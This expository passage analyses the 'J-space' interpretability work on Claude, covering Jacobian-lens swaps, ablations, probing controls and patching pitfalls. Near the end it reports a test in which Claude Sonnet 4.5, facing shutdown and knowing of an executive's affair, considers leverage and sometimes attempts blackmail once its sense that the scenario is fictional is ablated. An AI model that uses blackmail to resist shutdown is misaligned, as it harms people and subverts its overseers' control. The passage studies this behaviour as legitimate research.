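Suppose a researcher slightly changes the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at one position in a text. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in a final vector changes per unit of change in each number of $h_{\ell,t}$, as long as the change is tiny. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

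$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the position where its effect appears. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this matrix as a shortcut through the remaining layers and gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

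$W_U$ is the matrix that converts the model's final vector into logits, and "norm" rescales the vector first.

The average favors directions that make the model more likely to say a word across many texts. Suppose nudging direction A raises the logit of "spider" by 0.9 in one text out of ten and has no effect in the rest, while nudging direction B raises it by 0.3 in all ten. The averages are 0.09 for A and 0.3 for B, so the lens links "spider" more closely to B, even though A has the largest effect in any single text.

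Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, a direction corresponding to one token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. The J-space therefore includes only combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 or fewer, with non-negative weights. It shares its units with everything else the model represents and accounts for at most about 10 per cent of activation variance.

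To exchange France for China, Gurnee and colleagues take the two J-lens vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$. They calculate how much of each vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and write them back:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which allows for overlap between the two directions, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the activation contains 5 units of France and 1 of China, it contains 1 of France and 5 of China after the swap. The swap doesn't change the word "France" in the prompt or anything the model represents about France along other directions, so if the model now names Beijing as the capital, it must have taken the country from the swapped amounts. If it still names Paris, it has probably used another source.

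A swap could also work by inserting the answer itself. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, but it answered 6 after "spider" was swapped for "ant". The vector for "ant" might contain some of the vector for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly on a set of similar two-step questions and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the unspoken middle step, such as "spider", took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, as expected if later layers still had to compute the answer.

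In an arithmetic example, the model represents 21 and then 42 while working out $(4+17) \times 2 + 7$, before it answers 49. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped 42 for 63, the model favoured 70, which is $63 + 7$. When they swapped 21 for 63, it favoured 133, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$. In both cases, the favoured answer was the result of applying the remaining operations to 63, which is the kind of change the availability criterion requires.

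### One swap, several questions

The larger test used countries, months, animals and number words. For each category, Gurnee and colleagues chose four contents and wrote four questions as sentences to complete. Four contents give 12 ordered pairs, such as France replaced by China, so there were 12 trials per question and 192 in all. Each country was tested only on the four questions about countries, so the 16 questions do not represent 16 consumers of the same content.

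A trial succeeded if the correct answer for the inserted content became the model's most likely next token. This happened on 76 of the 192 trials (40 per cent). Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number to 101 (53 per cent). *J-Space* (2026), an independent article on the Hugging Face website, treats these figures as evidence that many operations reuse the content, but that it does not fully control the answers.

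Countries did far better than average. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country trials succeeded, while none of the 48 number-word trials did. The other 34 successes came from months and, less often, animals. Anthropic's plain-language summary illustrates flexible use with the example of France. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency and continent. The same may not hold for every kind of content.

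Swaps failed most often where the original content was only weakly present in the J-space, partly because a swap can only exchange existing amounts. Swapping 5 units of France with 1 of China changes each amount by 4, but swapping 0.5 with 0.3 changes each by only 0.2, which may barely affect the later layers. After a failed swap, the model usually kept its original answer, but the answer that matched the inserted content often appeared lower in the ranking. Many of these swaps may therefore have been too weak.

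Doubling the strength is an imperfect remedy. If the shift grows from 4 to 8, the amounts 5 and 1 become −3 and 9, which the model might never produce by itself. Success would then show that consumers can respond to the direction for China, but not that they do so at natural strengths. A better experiment would copy the amount of China from a run in which the sentence mentions China, so that the consumers receive the amount they normally do.

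The swaps of number words may have failed because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in the workspace along directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match. The arithmetic example partly fits the first explanation, since swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect there, while swapping the calculated values 21 and 42 did have an effect. If the number words never entered the J-space, the 48 failed trials are poor evidence about broadcast, because $W$ held no number for the swap to replace. They are still evidence against treating the J-space as the shared variable for every kind of content.

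Some interventions fail because of the tool used to make them. The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a name that the model splits into several tokens. For such names, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" from the model's average activations just before it would output the name. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the opening tokens of the two names did not produce this change.

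### Counting how often the answers switch together

Even a high average can hide a failure of availability, which requires every relevant consumer to switch. Suppose that four readouts each switch in half of the trials. If they do so independently, all four switch together in

$$0.5^4 = 6.25 \text{ per cent}$$

of the trials. If one shared cause makes them all switch or all fail, they switch together in 50 per cent. In the independent case, most swaps would leave the model with a mixture, such as the capital of China and the language of France. The success rate at double strength, 53 per cent, could come from either kind of system.

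The appendix to the study by Gurnee and colleagues offers a way to tell. It shows the outcome of each trial in a grid for each question, with the original content in the rows and the inserted one in the columns. By laying the four grids for countries over one another, one can count the pairs that switched on every question. Gurnee and colleagues discuss the totals rather than this joint count, and the totals don't settle the matter. The six failures could fall on six different pairs, which leaves 6 of the 12 pairs with four correct answers, or on only two pairs, which leaves 10. Independent switching at the observed rate would give

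$$12 \times 0.875^4 \approx 7$$

which lies inside that range. For months and animals together, anything from none to 8 of the 24 pairs could have switched on all four questions.

The joint count also needs the right comparison, since some pairs are easier to swap than others. Suppose that half of the pairs switch on each question with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with a probability of 0.1. The average is again 50 per cent, but all four answers switch together in

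$$\frac{0.9^4 + 0.1^4}{2} \approx 33 \text{ per cent}$$

of the trials, although the four questions switch independently within every pair. A researcher who compared this with 6.25 per cent would wrongly infer a shared cause. She could avoid the mistake by testing each pair in many differently worded texts. If a particular pair switches on each question 80 per cent of the time, independence predicts joint switching in 41 per cent of the texts, and a shared cause allows up to 80.

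One part of this test is unusually easy in a transformer. Earlier positions in a text can't depend on later ones, so if a researcher puts different questions after the same text, the model's activations over that text are identical each time. She can test the same state with any number of questions, which nobody can do with a human brain. The questions about countries, however, came in separate sentences, such as one about the capital of France and one about the language most people in France speak, so the model's state already differed before it answered.

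Even if every readout switched together, that would not show how France came to be in the J-space. The swap covers every position and a whole band of layers, so it could overwrite several separate representations of the country at once. In the earlier number example, writing 5 into three separate contests produced the same readouts as writing it into one broadcast.

### Tasks that follow the swap and tasks that ignore it

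Gurnee and colleagues also tried to find tasks where the model's answers would not follow the swap. In one experiment, they gave the model four kinds of task for each of eight passages that never named their language, though it was obvious. Another experiment used 11 passages and asked the model to keep lines of text to a similar length, report the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. The table shows one passage from each experiment. The swap exchanged Spanish for French in the language passage and moved every count in the forties up by 20 in the line-length passage.

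| Task | Content visible in the J-space? | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | yes | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | yes | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | yes | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway | yes | yes | yes |
| Report the number of characters | yes | 46 | 65 |
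| Give the first letter of that number | yes | F | S |
| Continue the text and break the line | no | usual place | same place |

The word for "hello" also changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the pre-euro currency changed from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, report and inference followed the swap on essentially every trial. This is better evidence of joint switching than the 192 trials, because if four readouts each switch on 98 per cent of trials, all four must switch together on at least 92 per cent. However, eight passages are a small sample, and these consumers all end in a short spoken answer about language.

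In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space meets their computational condition for global availability, the capacity to select a piece of information for flexible processing. The language-swap result supports their conclusion for report and inference. But text continuation is also a consumer under a literal reading of the criterion, because it can take Spanish or French as input and responds differently to each. The swap did not change the continuation, so the J-space fails the criterion if continuation counts as a consumer.

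It is less clear whether the swap could have affected continuation. In the language experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vectors only at the tokens of the question. The passage kept its original activations, so attention heads could still read "Spanish" from dozens of positions there. Detecting a change of language raises the same problem, because the model could have detected the French sentence while processing the passage and stored the result before the swap had any effect.

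The line-length experiment applied the swap at every position, so unswapped positions can't explain its result. But when the model only had to break lines, no number appeared in the J-space, so there was nothing to swap. The other experiment did have the content in the J-space, but swapped it in only part of the text.

The researcher could show the model a text with little evidence about its language, such as a list of dates or place names, add the J-lens vector for "French" at every position, and let it continue. If the model wrote in French, continuation can use the J-space and had merely followed stronger evidence in the Spanish passages. If it wrote in French no more often than without the intervention, but still named French as the language, the J-space probably can't effectively influence continuation.

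### Is "automatic" a circular label?

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks such as continuing a text "automatic" and expect them to bypass the J-space, as practised skills are supposed to bypass the human workspace. They add that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that does not depend on the J-space. That definition would make it impossible to refute the claim that the J-space reaches every non-automatic task, because any task the swap did not affect would count as automatic.

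The label "automatic" also fits some cases better than others. Detecting a change of language requires answering an explicit question, which looks more like a report than a habit. Recalling a single fact is another of their examples, but swapping the countries reliably changed answers about capitals. This is probably because the model has two ways to recall such facts. It can use the word "France" when the J-space is disabled, but an active "China" in the J-space overrides that word. If so, the J-space can control a task without being necessary for it, and whether researchers call the task automatic depends on which experiment they run.

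Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and their ablation results show how hard this is to guess. At each position they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for tokens the model was about to say. Even the heaviest version of this ablation barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or extracting answers from a text, but it reduced accuracy on two-step questions, such as the one about the spider, nearly to zero. Accuracy also fell sharply on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, although many trivia questions seem to need only one fact.

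Their results suggest a way to avoid this circularity. Ablation did much less damage on school mathematics problems when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. They attribute this to the written steps taking over the J-space's role. If so, the tasks that benefit most from written working should be the ones that depend most on the J-space. A researcher can measure that benefit without the J-lens, rank the tasks by it, and only then run the swaps. If a task benefited a lot from written working but was unaffected by a strong, well-placed swap, that would be evidence against the J-space being a workspace.

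She could also vary a single consumer, such as text continuation. The model could do the routine task of continuing a Spanish passage in Spanish, or the unusual one of continuing it in the language that comes after Spanish alphabetically. Both tasks produce text and depend on the passage's language. If only the unusual task's output changed with the swap, the difference would come from what the model had to do with the content rather than from the kind of output.

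### Broadcast in the weights

A workspace should also have connections that carry its contents to many parts of the network. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP responds to each J-lens vector, compared with random vectors of the same length. This "gain" is close to 1 in the early layers and rises to about 10 in the middle layers. It stays close to 1 in all layers for the directions that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream.

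Many neurons also seem to take input from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, and divided the features into six equal groups by how closely each aligned with a few J-lens vectors. They found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. If alignment made no difference, each group would contain the best match for about 17 per cent of the neurons. In the early part of the middle layers, the most closely aligned group contained the best match for up to 42 per cent, and the least aligned group for 6 per cent.

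The method may partly explain this result, because the J-lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's output, and directions that later layers amplify will tend to have large effects. This is less of a problem for the measurements with autoencoder features, because a different method found those features, but Gurnee and colleagues still used the J-lens to sort them. High gain also doesn't show that each neuron uses the content appropriately. A strong signal could change the outputs of many consumers in the wrong way, as in the earlier example where a consumer produced 17 when it should have produced 6.

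Attention heads must also move information between positions. Gurnee and colleagues selected the top 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers by how strongly they carry J-lens vectors without scrambling them. They then ablated these heads while testing whether the model could report an injected concept. In that test, they added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model processed the user's message, and later asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

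The model reported the injected concept at a rate of 0.54 with all its heads and 0.09 with the selected heads ablated. Ablating equal numbers of random heads from the same layers didn't lower the rate. Ablating the selected heads had little effect on ordinary predictions, changing the most likely next token at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. So the model doesn't need the selected heads for everything it does.

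This is good causal evidence that reports depend on a small group of relays. But it covers only one kind of report, and availability means that several consumers can use the same content. The natural next step is to ablate the same heads during the country questions and language tasks. If the answers about capital, language and continent all stopped following an earlier swap, the relays would serve several consumers. If only verbal reports about injected thoughts suffered, the relays would seem to serve mainly verbal report.

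### Changes that reach only some answers

A change can also fail to spread because the model stores the same information in several forms. Gurnee and colleagues describe related work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model represents an entity's name or traits in different "slots", depending on whether the text is discussing that entity now or mentioned it earlier. Only the slot for the current entity is accessible when the model answers an explicit question. Suppose a story has moved from Ana, a doctor, to Ben. A probe might find "doctor" in the slot for earlier entities, but changing it there might not affect an answer about Ana's job. That slot does represent her job, but the process that answers the question doesn't use it.

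Editing a model's knowledge runs into a similar difficulty. An editing method changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues used about 5,000 edits to test whether the model also updated other facts that should change as a result. The methods they tried often failed to do this consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

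These failures don't count directly against a workspace, because an edit changes what the model has stored, while a swap changes which content it is currently using. When a swap replaces France with China, the weights already contain consistent facts about China. An edit that makes London the capital of Poland adds one new fact but leaves many old ones that still fit Warsaw.

The J-lens could show where such an edit stops having an effect. A researcher could ask the edited model which river flows through Poland's capital and check which city appears in the J-space before the model answers. If "Warsaw" appeared and the model named the Vistula, the edit would not have changed how the model recalls the capital for this question. If "London" appeared and the model still named the Vistula, the new city would have entered the J-space without controlling the choice of river, which would be a failure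 of availability.

### Tests on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so independent tests depend on models with public weights. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on one such model for his commentary. Gurnee and colleagues have released the J-lens code and the prompts from their main experiments.

*J-Space* reports a small reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, words for body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The older logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step directly to an earlier layer, showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

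This suggests that the J-lens can find an unspoken intermediate step in a much smaller model from another company. But this readout from one prompt shows only that the content is present, not that consumers use it. A test of availability on Gemma would have to swap "spider" for another animal, ask about the animal's legs, diet and habitat, and report the joint count for each pair of animals. This would be a demanding test, since swapping animals rarely worked in Sonnet 4.5.

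## Testing whether a losing content can still be used

When an experimenter replaces France with China, the answers show what the model can do with China but reveal little about France, which is still in the prompt and may still affect other processes. The exclusion criterion concerns the losing content, so a researcher has to find a content that lost before applying it.

Suppose a researcher asks a language model to pick a black-and-white animal and say what it eats, and the model answers "bamboo". It seems to have picked a panda, but a probe also finds "zebra" in its activations. The researcher deletes the zebra direction and the model still answers "bamboo". This result alone doesn't show that the two animals competed, that the zebra lost, or that the model could no longer use it.

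This argument makes three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that the probe found something the model represents, that a harmless ablation means the content was unused, and that an unused content must have lost a competition.

### What a successful probe has found

A probe can learn to give the right answers even if the network hasn't computed them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens in ELMo, an older, recurrent language model. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar can't predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

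A probe with one hidden layer was right 97.3 per cent of the time on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. The linear probe can't memorise random tags as easily, so its high score on the real tags is better evidence about ELMo. In the zebra example, the researcher could pair cue words such as "stripes" with animals at random and see whether her probe learned those pairings about as well as the real ones.

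*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag, and the task no longer resembles natural language. This makes it harder to decide how large the gap between the scores on the real task and the control task should be.

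Even a well-controlled probe may find information that does not help the network with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences. For one of the recurrent networks, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent when the training sentences varied in tense. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

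Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, the same probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, whether or not the training sentences varied in tense. Ravichander and colleagues then replaced the sentences with strings of letters. They trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted "c" into half the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. It was harder to detect in networks with smaller internal vectors.

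None of these networks was a transformer, but the residual stream of a large transformer also has a lot of capacity, so a probe may find a content there only because nothing forced the network to discard it. Neither tense in the sentence networks nor the letter "c" in the string network had a competing content.

### What a harmless ablation has ruled out

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined probing with ablation in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Deleting one direction is often not enough, because another may carry the same information. They therefore trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted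 the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After deleting the property (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

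The probes detected phrase boundaries well, but deleting the boundary information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property harmed word prediction, although six properties are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

In this test BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which explains the high scores. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT predicted it correctly 57.7 per cent of the time. Deleting information about where phrases start reduced this to 56.9 per cent, and deleting information about where they end reduced it to 56.2 per cent. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random deletion. So phrase boundaries may be of some use when the word is hidden, although a researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that they were unused.

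The network can also restore information that the researcher deletes. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible. Probes on later layers still recovered most of it, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. The method removes only information that a linear probe can read, so later layers can rebuild the property from what remains in nonlinear form.

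Redundancy has the same effect. Suppose a consumer produces its output whenever

$$z_1 + z_2 \ge 1$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two copies of the same content, each with a strength of 1. Deleting either copy changes nothing, but deleting both stops the output. A researcher who tested the copies one at a time would declare each of them unused, although the consumer depends on them.

A content that a probe can decode, but whose ablation does no harm, may therefore have a history quite unlike that of a defeated rival:

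- It was never a candidate. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. When they asked Claude for that word, it answered "unacceptable", and no word for the part of speech appeared in the J-lens readouts. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Nothing had kept it out before, but the first question didn't call for it.
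- It is a by-product of earlier training or of some other computation, like tense in the sentence networks.
- It is a redundant copy of a content the network does use.
- It serves a consumer nobody measured. The character count that Claude uses to break lines would look idle to someone who tested only its opinions about the text.

In the human experiments, contents that people fail to notice often remain decodable too, which is another reason for caution. Finding a content with a probe doesn't show whether it won, lost or never competed.

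### The J-space and the rest of a concept

Gurnee and colleagues compared two parts of a concept's representation, one inside the J-space and one outside it. In their first comparison, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To represent each concept without relying on the J-lens, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into the part that 16 J-lens vectors could best reconstruct and the remainder.

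The second comparison used two-step questions, in which the model has to infer something it doesn't output, such as which country a description refers to. The researchers averaged activations over texts that implied the same unstated content in different ways. In both comparisons, they replaced one content with another along either the J-space part alone or the remainder alone.

| | Naming the item | Two-step questions |
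|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| A swap succeeds if the new answer is | in the top five | the most likely |
| Success with J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder, J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The two columns use different definitions of success, so the 5 and 28 per cent don't show that the remainder matters more for two-step questions. Comparing rows within each column is more useful, especially the last row. Changing the remainder might cause later layers to recompute the new concept and write it into the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from the unmodified run. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared, so changing the remainder had worked mainly by changing the J-space.

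One detail makes the first column look more dramatic than it should. The researchers rescaled the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5 per cent of a vector's variance is naturally only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.065}{0.935}} \approx 0.26$$

times as long as the remainder, so the rescaling strengthened it almost fourfold in relation to the remainder. The figures of 59 and 5 per cent therefore compare how effective the two parts are at equal size, not how much each contributes in an ordinary run. The result with the J-space held fixed doesn't depend on comparing the two parts. The same kind of change to the remainder succeeded on 5 per cent of trials when the J-space could respond to it, and on none when the J-space was held fixed.

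The J-lens also selects directions for their effect on what the model says, so the J-space part has an advantage when the task is to name something. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model uses the swapped content to reach its answer without naming that content.

These results support the idea of a privileged format, where most of the network can't use the remainder until it has been converted into that format. But being unused doesn't necessarily mean that a content has lost to another one. The J-space part of "rugby" and its remainder represent the same sport, so a difference between them can't show that rugby lost to soccer.

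The experiments also avoided close rivals. In the naming task with J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues inserted only items outside the model's ten most likely answers. This made the successful swaps more impressive, because the intervention had to promote an unlikely word. But it meant they did not test the runner-up, the item most likely to have competed with the winner.

### Contents that leave the J-space

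In another experiment, which comes closer to a competition, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of up to 80 words and checked which words ranked among the top 25 J-lens readouts at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked that high in at least one middle layer, and typically one or two did in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole category ranked that high after the first few words, including words the model hadn't read yet.

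When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours soon replaced the animals in the readouts. Words could stay in the J-space long after the model had read them while their category continued. The animals therefore seem to have disappeared because the category changed rather than because time passed, which looks like displacement by the colours.

But the readouts don't show whether the model could still use the animals. The word "shark" remains in the text, and attention heads at later positions can attend to it. If someone asked for the first animal on the list, the model might answer correctly and bring "shark" back into the J-space to do so. "Shark" would then resemble a losing content in IDA's buffer, which is absent from the current broadcast but available a moment later. To test this properly, researchers would ask several questions about the shark after colours had replaced animals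 in the J-space, and compare the answers with those for a list of only animals.

A model can't reliably exclude a content when told to. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore something while copying an unrelated sentence, it appeared in the J-space less often than when they asked the models to think about it, but more often than when they gave no such instruction, in which case it was almost always absent. Mentioning the unwanted content seems to bring some of it into the J-space.

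Two contents can also share the J-space. Models could hold two concepts at the same token position when asked to, but had difficulty holding one while doing multi-step arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache see this as evidence of limited capacity, though they describe the loss of performance as moderate. Such interference is weaker than exclusion, because a content can make another task harder without making a competing content unusable.

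### Right answers that a model never gives

Factual questions seem to offer clearer examples of losing content. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then tested whether the models' internal activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the models' outputs did.

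They paired every correct answer $a$ with every incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$ and counted how often a scoring method $S$ preferred the correct one:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

One score was the probability that the model would generate the answer. Another was the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The third came from a linear probe on the model's activations after it had read the question and the answer.

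In their example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and pairing each with the four wrong answers gave eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the "True" replies in five, and the probe in all eight. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

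On average, the probe scored 40 per cent higher than the best method based on outputs. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2 per cent when the answer also had to have a generation probability below 1 per cent.

The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues doesn't show that "BMW" suppressed "Volvo Buses" as a candidate. They supplied "Volvo Buses", the right answer, themselves, and the probe read the model's activations after it had appeared in the text. The right answer may never have come up while the model was generating "BMW". Similarly, someone who can't recall an actor's name may recognise it at once on a cast list, but that wouldn't prove the name had been competing in her mind beforehand.

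A second result fits this explanation. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers added the correct answers missing from the samples, accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent. So in many cases the probe's choice had been wrong because the correct answer was not among the samples, rather than because the probe scored a wrong answer higher.

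The "True" replies are also relevant to exclusion, because the model gave "Volvo Buses" a 98 per cent probability of being correct when asked to check it, even though it almost never generated that answer. This check was poor, since the model gave "BMW Group" the same score, but across all models and kinds of question, checking ranked answers better than generation did. If the answers competed at all, the one that lost in generation was still partly usable for checking.

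To find a real loser, a researcher would have to look for "Volvo Buses" in the activations before any answer appears in the text. If she found it there alongside "BMW", she could then ask whether "BMW" kept "Volvo Buses" from being used.

### Removing the winner

The exclusion criterion requires that changing the losing content has no effect while the winner stays fixed. A content that isn't connected to any consumer would also meet this criterion. To show that competition excluded the loser, the researcher also has to remove the winner and see whether the loser takes its place.

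Let $x_a$ be the winning signal at its source, before the contest. If $a$ was all that kept $b$ out, then

$$Y_i\big(\mathrm{do}(x_a = 0)\big) = f_i(b)$$

for every consumer $i$ that $b$ can now reach. In the earlier number example, removing 3 should change the readouts from 6, 4 and 9 to 10, 6 and 25. If 5 was merely present somewhere in the network, removing 3 would leave the consumers with nothing to work on.

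The result depends on where the researcher removes the winner. In the circuit of two units that inhibit each other strongly, cutting the input to the winner lets the other unit recover. But deleting only the signal that the winner sends to later stages leaves the loser silent, because the winner is still inhibiting it. The same mistake is possible in a transformer, because removing the winner at a later layer doesn't undo inhibition that happened in an earlier one. If the researcher removes the winner too early, later layers may compute it again from the text. The researcher should therefore try different starting layers and, from each one onward, hold the winner at zero or at its average over unrelated texts.

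For the black-and-white animal, she could remove "panda" and ask in separate runs what the animal eats and where it lives.

| Food | Home | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| grass | Africa | Zebra was a rival and now reaches both consumers |
| grass | Asia | Zebra reaches only one of them |
| fish | Antarctica | A third candidate, penguin, has taken over |
| plants | the wild | No specific animal has taken over |
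| bamboo | Asia | Another copy of panda survived |

These answers are suggestive but not conclusive, because "grass" is a common answer for any animal. The researcher therefore needs a comparison text that suits a panda but not a zebra, such as one about a black-and-white bear. Suppose that removing "panda" produces answers about zebras in 60 per cent of runs with the original text and in 10 per cent with the text about the bear. The extra 50 percentage points depend on zebra having been a plausible candidate.

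The model might also have formed its representation of the zebra only after the panda was removed. To check, the researcher can delete the zebra direction where the probe first found it and remove the panda as well. If the answers about zebras disappear, they depended on the zebra content that was already there. Deleting that content would then matter only when the panda is also removed, as expected of a suppressed rival. Two redundant copies also show this pattern, but they support the same answer, whereas the panda and the zebra support different ones.

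Two interventions by Gurnee and colleagues resemble this test. One ablates the ten strongest J-lens directions. On ordinary texts, the ablated model still wrote fluently, but it lost specific inferences, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and its continuations became more generic. That could mean that no rival content was available to replace the winner. But the intervention removed ten directions at once, so it may have removed the runner-up too.

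The other, more selective intervention was tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played an assistant that learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared in the J-space, and so did "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake" and 27 related tokens, the model said the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

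Removing one content therefore let others guide the model's actions in a few cases. But "leverage" was already in the J-space, so "fake" hadn't excluded it. A more ordinary explanation is that a threat gives the model more reason to act once nothing marks it as fictional. In that case, the model reached a different conclusion from its remaining information, without any suppressed content becoming available. The experiment measured what the model did and wrote, but didn't test whether a particular losing content had become available for other uses.

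### When a patch creates a route

Removing the winner can miss a real rival if a copy of the winner survives. Patching can produce the opposite error, making a content look usable when the network would not ordinarily use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can change a model's output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway". The patch then seems to show where the model stores a content, although the part that carries the content has no effect on the output.

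A case with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is 1 when the text is about a zebra and −1 when it is about a panda, but no later layer reads it. A later layer does read the second number and would answer "grass" if it were 1, but in ordinary texts it is always 0. The two states are

$$h_{\text{zebra}} = (1, 0), \qquad h_{\text{panda}} = (-1, 0)$$

A researcher who searches for a direction that changes the answer may choose one halfway between the two numbers, $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Its component is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the zebra state and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the panda state. Copying the zebra value into the panda run gives

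$$\tilde{h} = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,u = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model answers "grass". The researcher has used a difference in the first number to switch on the second, which never carries information about the animal in ordinary runs. So she has not transferred the zebra or shown that a consumer can use it, although the answer makes it seem that she has.

The patched network does compute its answer from the new state, so the effect is real, and it shows that this direction can control the answer. But the exclusion criterion depends on whether the zebra can reach the consumer by itself, and the patch doesn't show that it can. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching, but they argue that it needs further evidence that the patched direction is the one the model uses.

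In the example, patching the two numbers separately exposes the problem. Neither patch has an effect, because nothing uses the first number and the second is 0 in both runs. This check is harder in a real model, where a researcher has to work out which parts of a direction affect later layers. The risk also grows if she tries thousands of directions, or lets any complicated function of the activations count as "zebra", because she will more easily find one that produces the answers she expects.

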